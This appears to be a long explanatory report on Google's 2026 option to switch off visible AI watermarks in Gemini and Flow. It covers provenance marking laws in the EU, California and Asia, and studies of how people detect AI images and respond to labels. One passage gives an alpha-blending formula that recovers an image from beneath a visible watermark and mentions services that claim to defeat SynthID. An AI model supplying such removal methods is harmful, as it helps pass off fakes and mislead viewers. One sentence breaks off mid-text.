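The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes roughly one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, either "overcast" or "grey" would do. The model normally chooses between them at random, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Anyone who holds the key can later test whether the choices in a passage fit. The test needs a fairly long passage and fails if every word has been rewritten.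 It works poorly on computer code and dense factual prose, where often only one word is right, and it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

Images and other supported files from Claude get C2PA metadata instead. According to Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company applies both kinds of mark to output from supported models in its own apps and, for text, through cloud partners such as AWS. The page describes no setting for turning them off. Six older models may not reliably watermark their text if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are.

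Google and Anthropic therefore treat hidden marks in much the same way, and neither lets ordinary users turn them off. Gemini's images also had a visible mark, which people could ask Google to remove, but Claude's text never had one. Google varies its visible mark by country, while Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. As a result, a European rule changes what Claude writes for someone in Brazil.

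Claude's text is also harder for readers to check. Anthropic offers a free public checker for files, but its text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Ordinary readers see a notice only if whoever publishes the text adds one. Article 50 requires a notice on AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

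### California: a visible label that users could choose

California's AI Transparency Act imposed a duty on Google that the EU's law did not. The state legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942. In 2025, AB 853 delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies that take effect later. The first phase covered publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

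The statute calls a hidden mark a "latent disclosure" and a visible one a "manifest disclosure". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces the version in force when Google announced its setting. Under that version, the provider "shall include" a latent disclosure and "shall offer the user the option to include" a manifest one. Google therefore had to offer a visible label, but the user could decline it.

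The hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Google therefore has good reason to keep both C2PA metadata, which can hold those details but is easy to lose, and SynthID, which is durable but has room for little more than the identifier.

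Providers also had to supply a free detection tool that told people whether an image, video or recording came from the provider's system. The tool had to let people upload a file or enter a web address, and it had to accept queries from other software. It was not allowed to reveal provenance data linked to a particular user. A provider that broke any of these rules faced a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counted as a separate violation, so a breach lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. Only the attorney general and other public lawyers could sue.

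#### Did the law prompt Google's setting?

No source shows that California's law prompted Google's decision, but the timing and form fit. Google announced an on-off choice twelve days after California began requiring one. The case of Ultra subscribers may be the best evidence for a connection. Google had announced no way for them to put the sparkle back on their images, and from 2 August 2026 the law entitled them to a visible label if they wanted it.

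However, the law never required Google to let free users turn the sparkle off, which was the part of the change that people noticed. The sparkle also probably did not meet the statutory standard. A manifest disclosure had to identify the content as AI-generated in a way that was conspicuous and "understandable to a reasonable person", and it had to be very hard to remove where feasible. The sparkle is a small star that anyone can crop out, and a company designing a feature for this law would probably have used words. The demand recorded in Woodward's July poll is a simpler explanation for the change.

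#### SB 1000 ends the option

A bill to delete the visible option had already reached the California Assembly when Google acted. The bill, SB 1000, was by Senator Josh Becker, who had also written the original Act. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* placed it at item 61 on the Assembly's list for final debate on 10 August, four days before Google's announcement. It needed a two-thirds vote.

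The bill's supporters objected to visible labels for three reasons. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for senators, records concerns that such labels were easy to fake and could confuse people. It also quotes a letter from ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, which cites reports that offenders label real images of child abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere. Becker himself argued that visible labels imply that anything unlabelled is authentic, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) also prints his argument.

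The point about fakes is weaker than it seems, because anyone can type "AI-generated" under a real photograph, whatever the law requires of Google. At most, a forged label becomes more believable if people are used to seeing genuine ones. Becker's point is stronger, and it applies especially well to a label that users can switch off. If half the people who make images with Gemini turn off the sparkle, viewers can infer very little from its absence, but some will still take it as a sign that the picture is real. This is an argument against an optional label, and a legislator could answer it equally well by making the label compulsory or by abolishing it.

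SB 1000 became law on 30 September and took effect at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It ended California's requirement that providers offer a visible label, which had been in force for just under two months. The hidden disclosure remains compulsory and must now also state whether the AI system created or altered the content, a distinction the sparkle never made. The law also removes the one-million-user threshold, so small companies must mark their output too. Providers must now offer a "disclosure verification tool" instead of a detection tool, and they may use a third party's.

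The new version exempts minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes. On the same day, the state adopted a ban on deleting digital watermarks. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) mentions the ban in a single line and does not specify whether it applies to platforms, users or both.

California has moved the job of telling viewers what they are looking at from the image to the platform. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check what people post for standard provenance data and clearly show users what it reveals. A Gemini image without the sparkle could still appear with an AI notice on a social network if the hidden data reaches the platform intact and the platform can read it.

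California and the EU now have similar rules, partly by design. Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the three professors who chaired the working group on Section 1 of the European Code, who credit the California Act with an "instrumental role" in their marking rules. Now that the visible option is gone, neither California nor the EU requires a provider to offer a label that people can see.

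### China, India, South Korea and Vietnam

China had the earliest of these rules. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both a conspicuous label on the picture and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Article 9 has an exception a little like Google's setting. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep a record of who received the file for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Google's setting, in most places, removes the visible label without making the user responsible for adding one.

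India amended its information technology rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. A service that lets people make realistic synthetic images or videos must label them prominently, embed permanent metadata where technically feasible, and prevent anyone from removing either. Letting users turn off the visible mark conflicts directly with these requirements. The rules exclude routine edits such as colour correction and compression, as well as documents and teaching materials produced in good faith. The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label cover at least 10 percent of the image.

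South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It covers companies that offer AI products but not people who only use them. A machine-readable mark can be enough for ordinary output if the company also tells the user that AI made it. Images, video and sound that are hard to distinguish from reality need a notice that users can clearly recognise, though the rule is less strict for artistic works. The government promised at least a year without fines.

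Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides duties between providers and deployers, as European law does. Providers must add machine-readable marks, and deployers must clearly label content that imitates real people or re-enacts real events. Films and other artistic works can carry a less intrusive label. The law appears to allow Google to make its visible watermark optional, although implementing rules may require more.

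| Place | In force | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Provider | Provider, unless the user asks for a file without one; whoever posts it must declare it |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Provider may use one for ordinary output | Provider, for realistic output |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Provider, where feasible | Provider, for realistic output |
| Vietnam | 1 March 2026 | Provider | Deployer, for imitations of real people or events |
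| EU | 2 August 2026 | Provider (older systems from 2 December) | Deployer, for deepfakes |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Provider | Provider had to offer one until 30 September 2026; no duty since |

### One fake photograph under these laws

Suppose someone turns off Gemini's media watermark setting and makes a realistic photograph of a finance minister taking an envelope of cash at a meeting that never happened. The picture has SynthID and C2PA metadata but no visible sparkle.

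First, a public relations company in France makes the picture and posts it in September 2026. Google has met its obligation under Article 50 by adding the hidden marks. The company is a deployer, and the picture meets all three conditions for a deepfake, so the company has to tell viewers that it is AI-generated when they first see it, and can't rely on SynthID to do so. The employee who typed the prompt is not separately responsible. If a freelancer makes the picture under the company's control, the company is still the deployer. If the picture is evidently satire, the company can use a less obtrusive label, but it can't leave the label out.

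If a private person in the same city makes the same picture and posts it for fun, the AI Act doesn't require them to label it. According to the Commission's page, generating deepfakes and spreading them on social media in a personal capacity is a personal activity outside the Act's scope. The picture might still reach more people than the company's and mislead them just as badly. Defamation law and the platform's own rules still apply, but they don't put a label on the picture.

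If a private person regularly earns money from such posts, the activity becomes professional and the duty to disclose applies. A hobbyist whose account starts to bring in advertising income could become subject to this duty without noticing.

Paragraph 4 is harder to apply to a company that only reposts a picture someone else made. It binds deployers of the AI system that generated the deepfake, so read literally, it wouldn't cover a company that never used the system. Slaughter and May sees a related gap where someone removes the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely, since it is unclear how liability would then be divided between the provider, the platform and the person who posted it.

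California's AI Transparency Act regulates AI providers, platforms and makers of recording devices, so neither the company nor the private person has to label the picture. In September 2026 Google had to offer them a visible label, which both could refuse. A campaign that used the picture would have to consider the state's separate laws on election deepfakes, some of which opponents have challenged in court.

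India's rules would require Google to label the picture before the company or the private person downloaded it, so it should not exist there unlabelled. South Korea's would also require Google to give a clear notice, since the company and the private person are both only users of Gemini. China's would require both of them to declare that the picture was AI-generated when they posted it, and Vietnam's would require the company to label it.

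## 14 August 2026: what the new setting does and where it is missing

In Google's announcement on X, Josh Woodward wrote that people could now turn visible watermarks on or off in Gemini and Flow, "except in countries where it's required by law to keep them". He did not name the countries.

His post opened with "Papercut fixed". In software, a papercut is a small annoyance that never becomes urgent enough to fix. The term fits a complaint that had come sixth in Woodward's July poll, but it is less apt for a safety label, because a label that works for viewers will always annoy some of the people who make the pictures.

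Woodward explained Google's reasoning in a further post, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*: "We're striking a balance here between creative control and safety." Making the sparkle optional gives users creative control. For safety, Woodward pointed to SynthID and C2PA metadata, which stay in the files, and said people could still use Gemini or Search to check whether AI had made an image.

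He did not explain why the hidden marks were now enough, when in 2025 Google had thought that viewers needed a visible one too. TechRadar also remarked that Google had given no specific reason for the change. Google's best argument is probably that checking had become easier. When the sparkle became standard on Gemini images in August 2025, people could not yet upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether it contained SynthID. A year later they could, though this only helps people who think to ask.

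### The switches in Gemini and Flow

Google (2026) told users in a post from the Gemini account on X to find "Show watermark" in their settings, but the menu calls it "Media watermark". Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) places it third from the end of the Settings menu, where "On" keeps the sparkle and "Off" removes it. Flow has a separate switch, which Google describes on the Flow help page.

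| | Gemini | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the switch | Media watermark | Visible watermarking |
| Where it is | Settings | Drop-down menu under the profile picture |
| What it covers | Images, videos and music | Images and videos |
| Who can use it | Google's posts mention no paid plan | Adults with a Plus, Pro or Ultra subscription or a qualifying Workspace plan |
| Where the mark stays | Countries whose law requires it | India, South Korea and Vietnam |

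Changing the Gemini setting affects everything a user makes afterwards. Someone who wants an unmarked product shot for a client and a labelled joke picture for friends has to change the setting in between. Many people will presumably turn the sparkle off once and forget about it, so it will also be missing from pictures they would have been happy to label. Letting users choose at each download would have avoided this.

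Tom's Guide notes that the setting does not remove the mark from files a user has already downloaded, and Google's post refers only to "future images, videos, and music tracks". Android Authority had left open whether the option would apply to older files when it found the unfinished version in the Google app in July. Anyone who wants a copy of an older picture without the mark has to generate it again, which will probably produce a slightly different picture, or retouch the corner, which damages the signed record.

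In Flow, the change matters most to Plus and Pro subscribers, because Ultra members were already supposed to get videos without the visible watermark. The Flow setting can't remove the sparkle from a still image imported from Gemini, because the sparkle is already part of the picture. When a still becomes the first frame of a video, as in the work Lashari described, the user needs to turn off the Gemini setting before making the still and the Flow setting before making the clip.

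#### What is a visible watermark on a song?

Woodward's post covers songs from Lyria, but neither it nor the Gemini account's post explains what the visible mark on a song is. The Verge's *You can now turn off Google Gemini’s visible watermarks* links the sparkle only to Nano Banana and Omni.

The visible watermark most likely appears on a picture that accompanies the track, such as cover art. If so, the setting does not change the audio, and people who hear the song on the radio or in a video would not see the watermark even when it is on. An audible notice would reach them, but Google's announcement does not mention one.

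### The default, phones, and work accounts

Google's help pages for the setting were still unavailable when Search Engine Journal published its article on 17 August. The first reports therefore relied largely on the posts and on what reporters found in their own accounts, and the reports disagree on several points. Google's Help Centre now lists a page, "Manage watermark settings in Gemini Apps", where users can look up the current rules for their account.

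Android Authority wrote that creations would still have a visible watermark "when left on", which implies that the setting is on by default. But Pixel Magazine's *Google tira o logótipo do Gemini mas o rasto fica nos pixels* (2026), a Portuguese article that credits the news site Android Police, reported that some users found the setting already off.

That sentence is ambiguous. The same article describes Media watermark as an option that removes the logo when active, which is the reverse of how the switch works. "Off" could therefore mean that the mark was missing from the start or that its removal was not yet active. The writer calls the default curious, which suggests the first reading. If some accounts did start without the mark, they may have belonged to Ultra subscribers, whose images had officially had no sparkle since November 2025. Starting those accounts at Off would have changed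 nothing for them. This is a guess, and neither report establishes which default most people got.

This gap matters because many users never open a settings menu. If the visible sparkle is on by default, most casual Gemini pictures will probably keep it. If it is off by default, it will nearly disappear, even though Google still offers it.

**Phones.** The best evidence is Roboin's *No external tools needed* (2026), a web developer's account of testing the setting on 19 August. The switch was available only in the web version of Gemini, but turning it off there also removed the star from media made in the phone app. TechRadar also could not find the switch in the mobile apps and expected it to appear soon. Tom's Guide told readers to open "the Gemini app" or the website, which suggests that phones had the switch, but it doesn't describe testing this on a phone. Android Authority found the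 option in the Android app's code in July, so Google had probably planned a phone version all along.

**Work and school accounts.** According to Thairath Online's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026), organisational and educational accounts would not get the setting, but the Thai news site gives no source for this. Google's help page for Flow lists a range of business and education plans as eligible and describes the watermark switch without excluding them. An employee might therefore be able to turn off the visible watermark for videos in Flow but have to keep it in Gemini. That would be strange, because Google justified the change partly by creative control, and businesses have some of the strongest reasons to want images without a visible watermark.

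**Minors.** Flow users must be at least 18, so the question of whether minors can use the setting arises only in Gemini. Children can use Gemini, and Google's Help Centre has a guide for parents. The two announcement posts make no exception for age, but they don't mention work accounts either, so the omission is weak evidence that minors have the setting.

### The countries where the mark stays

By 17 August Google had not published a list of countries for the Gemini setting, according to Search Engine Journal. The closest available list is on the Flow help page, where Google says it applies a visible watermark automatically "if you reside in India, South Korea, or Vietnam". Search Engine Journal thought the Gemini setting probably worked the same way, which seems reasonable because the same laws apply to both products.

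India and South Korea are on the list because of their labelling laws. Vietnam is more surprising, because its law leaves visible labels to deployers. Google may be following implementing rules that go further than the law, or it may have preferred keeping the small star to risking a dispute with a regulator.

TechRadar added China to the exceptions. The addition probably makes little practical difference, because Google has not offered Gemini in mainland China.

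No EU country is on the Flow list, which is consistent with reading the AI Act as requiring only machine-readable marks from providers. Loupia (2026), in *Google vous laisse enfin retirer le filigrane de vos créations IA*, told readers of the French technology site Clubic on 15 August that they would soon be able to turn off the visible mark.

Thairath Online reported that Ultra subscribers in India, South Korea and Vietnam would get the switch after all, but attributed this only to "reports". The Flow page lists no such exception, and India's labelling rules don't depend on what the user pays. If the claim is true, Google would be giving a few customers an option that the law seems to forbid, so the claim needs better evidence.

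The word "reside" suggests that the rule depends on a user's home country rather than their current location. On that reading, a designer from Mumbai would still get the sparkle while visiting Paris, and a French tourist in Seoul could leave it off. Search Engine Journal instead paraphrases the rule as applying to people who create videos "from" those countries, which would reverse both cases. The Flow page doesn't explain how Google determines residence, but it warns that a VPN won't give people in unsupported regions access to Flow, so Google may use more than a network address to locate users.

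Either test concerns the person who makes the image or video. Under the exception, what people in India make with Gemini carries the visible mark, but they may still see Gemini content from other countries without it. For example, someone in France can make a video without the sparkle and send it to a phone in Delhi.

### Google Search

Woodward wrote that Search was "coming next" but, as Search Engine Journal noted, gave no date or details of how the setting would work there. It is unclear whether the setting has since arrived. It is also unclear whether Search would follow the user's existing choice in Gemini, as the phone app does, or have a third switch. Turning off the sparkle in Gemini therefore may not remove it from images made through Search.

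### Credentio: checking a file without uploading it

On 13 August, the day before Woodward's post, Google released Credentio, a free software library for checking C2PA metadata. Developers can build the library into their own programs, such as a photo viewer or a newsroom's picture system, so most people would use it without knowing it. Hanna (2026) reports in *Introducing Credentio* that the same code already runs in nearly 40 Google products, which have used it on tens of billions of files.

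A program that uses Credentio does all its checking on the user's device, without sending the file to Google or anyone else. Hanna lists four drawbacks of sending files to a server: loss of privacy, delay, bandwidth use and limits on file size.

Privacy is the most important of these for anyone with confidential material. A reporter who receives a leaked photograph may not want to upload it to a company's server to find out whether AI made it. Speed and bandwidth matter more to a platform, which might have to check millions of uploads a day. Such software makes California's coming duty on large platforms much cheaper to meet. File size is mainly a problem with video. Hanna says Credentio uses significantly less memory than other tools on files of several gigabytes, but the announcement gives no measurements.

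The library does not come with a list of trusted signers. Google's *Credentio*, the code's download page, directs developers to the official C2PA list, but they can supply any list. In the page's test procedure, a developer signs a picture with a home-made certificate and sets Credentio to trust the certificate's issuer, and Credentio then reports the signer as "trusted". A verdict from an unfamiliar app is therefore no more reliable than the list its developer chose.

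At its release, Credentio could only check records. By November Google had added a way to create them, so a small company could use it to sign its own images, though it would need a certificate that other people's software trusts. The library handles most common formats, including JPEG, PNG, MP4, MP3 and PDF, but not live video or SVG, a format often used for logos. Google also warns that Credentio is not an officially supported product and that it may change the code without notice in ways that break other programs. A newsroom that builds its checks on the library will need someone to maintain them.

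Credentio cannot detect SynthID, whose decoder Google does not release to the public. The check people can run privately therefore depends on the more fragile of the two hidden marks. If the leaked photograph is a screenshot, the reporter would still have to upload it.

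## August 2026: the charge that the change helps AI slop, and the evidence

Gizmodo's short, sarcastic article *Google Opens the Gates of AI Slop Hell* argues that people who churn out AI pictures no longer have to crop out the sparkle watermark. The remaining safeguards are C2PA metadata and SynthID. Metadata is trivial to delete, and most social networks strip some or all of it anyway, so someone spreading disinformation may not have to remove it themselves. SynthID is harder to remove, but Google did not design it to withstand deliberate attacks, and at least two commercial services claim to defeat it. Gizmodo concludes that the setting is one more step towards the "total erosion of everyone's ability to recognize AI-generated images at face value".

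The article's conclusion depends heavily on the words "at face value". Nobody can recognise SynthID or metadata that way, so the durability of the hidden marks, which takes up much of the article, has little bearing on that conclusion. Viewers lose whatever they used to learn from the visible sparkle.

Gizmodo also concedes that a visible mark is easy to remove: "Just crop or obfuscate it." This narrows the charge considerably, because the setting can therefore affect only pictures whose makers would have left the sparkle on. The article also overstates a smaller point when it calls removing the evidence of AI many enthusiasts' "top priority", since the request came sixth in Woodward's poll.

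### The case for letting people remove it

Pixel Magazine wrote that the sparkle watermark was only ever security theatre. Photoshop's AI tools can remove it in about six seconds, and some scripts remove it without AI by reversing a process called alpha blending.

Alpha blending is the usual way to lay a see-through logo over a picture. If x is the brightness of a pixel in the original, w the brightness of the logo and α the logo's opacity, the blended pixel has brightness

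y = αw + (1 − α)x.

Anyone who knows w and α can solve for the original:

x = (y − αw) / (1 − α).

If a white star, with brightness 255 on a scale of 0 to 255, is 40 percent opaque and covers a pixel of brightness 100, the blended pixel has a brightness of 0.4 × 255 + 0.6 × 100 = 162. The second formula turns 162 back into 100. A retouching tool estimates what was under the star, whereas a script like this recovers it, apart from small rounding and compression errors.

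Android Authority had complained in July that the sparkle was unsightly, could hide important parts of an image, and forced heavy Gemini users to take an extra manual step before using a picture. Lashari had a more serious version of the same problem, with stars drifting through Flow videos. Defenders of the change could add that Gemini's main rivals had no visible mark and that Gemini's hidden marks stay in the file.

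Pixel Magazine also pointed out that people who are open about using AI can still say so in a caption, as they would with a stock photo. But it complained that users have practically no control over the invisible mark, which a company decides on, whereas they could see the sparkle and decide what to do about it. This is an objection to too much marking, the opposite of Gizmodo's complaint.

These replies refute the idea that the sparkle was a barrier, but they are weaker against the idea that it was useful information. A label that is easy to remove can still inform people if few have a reason to remove it.

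### Whose pictures lose the mark

So the question is who would have left the sparkle alone. Three kinds of people post Gemini pictures, and the setting affects them differently.

People who want to pass off a fake as a photograph already had reason to remove the sparkle before August, and they could do it for free. Those who post in bulk could use a script to remove it from a whole batch. The switch saves them much time only if they were retouching by hand, which at six seconds per image would take 50 minutes for 500 images, compared with one click. The switch may even leave a deceiver slightly worse off, because a file that nobody has retouched keeps its signed C2PA record intact.

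Careless posters don't mean to deceive anyone and don't think about labels. They make a picture of a flooded street or a politician in a silly hat and post it. With the sparkle on by default, their pictures are labeled without any decision on their part. This is the group for which a default visible mark changes what viewers see. Many slop producers probably belong to it too, because they want clicks and don't much care whether people know the pictures were made with AI.

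Honest users would still say in the caption that they used AI, so their first viewers lose nothing when the sparkle watermark is removed. But if someone saves the picture and reposts it without the caption, new viewers won't see that disclosure, whereas the sparkle would have stayed on the picture.

| Who makes the picture | Sparkle on by default | Sparkle off |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deceivers | Viewers usually see no mark, because the maker removes it | Viewers see no mark; the signed record is more likely to be intact |
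| Careless posters | Viewers see the mark | Viewers depend on the platform to add a label |
| Honest users | Viewers see the mark and a caption | Viewers see the caption, until someone reposts the picture without it |

#### How many posts depended on it

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much viewers stood to lose. The researchers collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026, using 15 search words on public affairs, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five on AI itself. Three of them then classed a random 500 posts by hand and found 141 that were AI-generated or 3D-rendered.

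Of those 141 posts, 31 had a visible AI mark or notice in the picture itself. On 14 of the 31, the only mark in the picture was the small Gemini sparkle in the bottom-right corner, so some people were posting images without removing it. However, 25 of the 31 posts also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. A mark in the picture was the only notice on the other six, about 4 percent of the 141, and some of those marks may not have been Gemini's.

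Four percent is a small share of a very large number of posts. The sample is too small and too dependent on its search terms to give a rate for any platform. Many of the posts must also predate the new setting, since the researchers accepted anything uploaded after 25 August 2023.

Platforms already label some of what careless users post. On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools. Within 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, including all seven uploads of Gemini's test image and test video. Those two files still had the visible sparkle watermark, but the detection methods the platforms describe mostly rely on hidden signals and on their own AI tools, so the result would probably have been similar without it.

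Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported a worse result earlier in 2026, after a journalist posted more than 200 AI images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram labelled only 14 percent of those posted there, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. The two tests used different mixes of tools, so the difference can't all be counted as progress. Platform labels also don't help when a picture arrives in a private message or on a website. In those places, a sparkle that a careless poster left on may have been the only sign that the picture was AI-made. The sparkle could also have given fact-checkers a quick lead, because it identifies the tool, though it is unclear how often it settled a case before August 2026.

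### Telling AI images from photographs unaided

If people could reliably spot AI images by eye, losing the sparkle wouldn't matter. The recent experiments mostly suggest that they can't.

The most encouraging result comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (February 2025), in which participants recognised 76 percent of AI images and 74 percent of real photographs. The success rate for individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 percent, and the images recognised most often had obvious giveaways. Those giveaways are disappearing; Android Authority remarked in July 2026 that people no longer need to worry about garbled lettering or extra fingers.

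People did worse in later tests. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people completed 233 online sessions of 20 images each. They averaged 54 percent, where guessing would give 50, and those who tried again barely improved. They took about seven seconds per image, which is probably longer than most pictures get in a feed. But Pavão chose the 120 images to be difficult, pairing real photographs with carefully selected Midjourney pictures, so the score is weak evidence of how well people spot slop that nobody has selected with care.

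How well people recognise AI images also depends on what the picture shows. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 58 percent of AI images of everyday life but only 40 percent of those showing more sensitive situations. In the group shown the sensitive images, 89 percent said that when they couldn't decide, they leaned towards calling a picture AI-generated. People who do that should catch many fakes, but also mistake some real pictures for fakes. Since the group missed most of the fakes, they presumably felt sure that many of them were real. A little training with examples raised recognition of AI images from 42 to 56 percent.

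People in all these tests were told to look for AI. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary reading. They gave 2,870 British adults a real news article about protests in California, illustrated with either a news agency photograph or a closely matched picture from OpenAI's DALL·E, and asked only afterwards whether the image was AI-generated. When the image had no label or credit, people were about equally likely to say yes to the real photograph (47.2 percent) and the AI image (45.8 percent).

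| Study | Task | AI images recognised | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Mixed AI images and photographs | 76% | about 75% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 58% | 69% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Sensitive scenes | 40% | 60% |
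| Pavão | Difficult images | — | 54% |
| Adena and colleagues | One matched pair, judged from memory | 46% | about 49% |

Adena and colleagues used only one pair of pictures and asked a forced yes-or-no question about something people had stopped looking at, which is a hard test. But experts struggle too. Three researchers with long experience of AI content examined the 500 social media posts with no time limit, and five posts they had classed as unclear or showing no sign of AI turned out to have a platform's AI label.

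Gizmodo is therefore right that people need help to recognise AI images. But Google's change can't have done much to erode their ability to recognise good fakes unaided, because they had largely lost it before the change.

### Noticing a small star in the corner

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether the sparkle gave people that help, so the evidence comes from studies of other marks.

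In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), sighted participants found watermarks among the easiest signs of AI content to understand. One participant, who already knew the music generator Suno, recognised an AI-made song at once because the accompanying picture was watermarked with Suno's name. Another said a faint watermark is easy to miss unless people are looking for it, and some suggested stronger contrast or a solid background. One person expected people to miss notices because they look at the centre of whatever is in front of them.

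All of this counts against a small, wordless star in a corner. Rijsbosch and colleagues also doubted that an average user would always understand the Gemini sign. Blind people can't perceive the star, because it is part of the image and gives a screen reader no text to read aloud.

The experiment with the California article suggests that many readers miss even written labels. Adena and colleagues put a caption under some of the pictures. A caption stating that DALL·E had created the AI image significantly raised the number of people who recognised it as AI. But crediting the real photograph to its agency lowered the share who took it for AI only from 47.2 to 42.9 percent. People spent more than a minute and a half on the page on average, much longer than they give a corner mark in a feed, yet the researchers think many of them didn't attend to the captions.

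Software notices the sparkle very well. In an experiment in *That's another doom*

In a 2025 study by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, human viewers saw a much clearer corner mark than Gemini's sparkle, the words "AI-Generated" in black on white. Of those who saw such labels, 58 percent thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested how well Gemini could detect its own pictures. Gemini recognised all of them when they had both the sparkle and SynthID, and 90 percent after the researchers cropped out the sparkle and left SynthID in place. The sparkle evidently served as a shortcut for Gemini, but the test did not measure whether a person scrolling past would see it.

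### What labels do to belief, trust and sharing

Suppose a viewer does notice. The effect on belief is real and fairly small.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two American experiments from October and December 2023, in which 7,579 people saw a social media post with a misleading AI image, with or without a label. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. But every image was both AI-made and misleading, so the experiments couldn't show how labels affect the rest of a feed.

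*Implied Authenticity Effect*, an April 2025 study by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested 877 German Instagram users, most of them young and well educated. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and judged whether the event in each had taken place. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

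The "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42), or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 ("definitely not authentic") to 1 ("definitely authentic"). The "Misleading" label was no more effective, which suggests that people treat any label as a general warning and pay little attention to its wording.

These labels were words, so the sparkle probably had a weaker effect. If only a third as many viewers notice and understand the sparkle, the average drop would be about 0.09 standard deviations instead of 0.27, though the one-third figure is a guess.

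#### True claims and unlabelled fakes

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested more combinations by having 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the EU, each judge 24 posts. Twelve posts had AI images, six with false claims and six with true ones. The other twelve paired human-made images with false and true claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels with deliberate mistakes.

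When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9 percent of the time with the label and 82.1 percent without it. The label reduced the share who were fooled from about 18 in 100 to 15. This is a useful reduction, but most people doubted the claim even without the label.

The labels also made people less willing to believe true claims that came with a labelled AI image, and more willing to believe false claims that came with a human-made one. People seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim was true, although it only described how the image was made.

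To see whether the gains outweighed the losses, the researchers calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well people separate true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

H is the share of true claims that people accept, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person who accepts half of all true claims, that drop is equivalent to accepting 34 percent of false claims instead of 32 percent. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it means people did slightly worse with labels. It also depends on the mix of posts, since a feed with more AI fakes and fewer misused photographs would have made the labels look better.

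The German experiment partly supports Senator Becker's worry that unlabelled pictures look authentic when others have labels. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, about a fifth of the direct effect. Most of that increase seems to have been for real photographs, where it does no harm. For unlabelled AI images alone, the increase was 0.011 on the scale from 0 to 1, which Pawelczyk and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

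Taken literally, those estimates imply that labels harm people's judgement of AI images more than they help only when there are more than about eight unlabelled fakes for every labelled one. Real feeds may well have such a ratio. But labels that rare would presumably also give viewers less false confidence, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the implied-authenticity problem is a poor reason on its own for dropping a visible mark.

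#### Sharing, and the price of being open

In the American experiments, a plain AI label made people believe a post less but had little effect on whether they said they would share, like or comment on it. People share things because they're funny or infuriating as well as because they're true. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent to people but didn't change their engagement either. Whether labels reduce engagement isn't settled, because Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which engagement with AI-labelled content declined.

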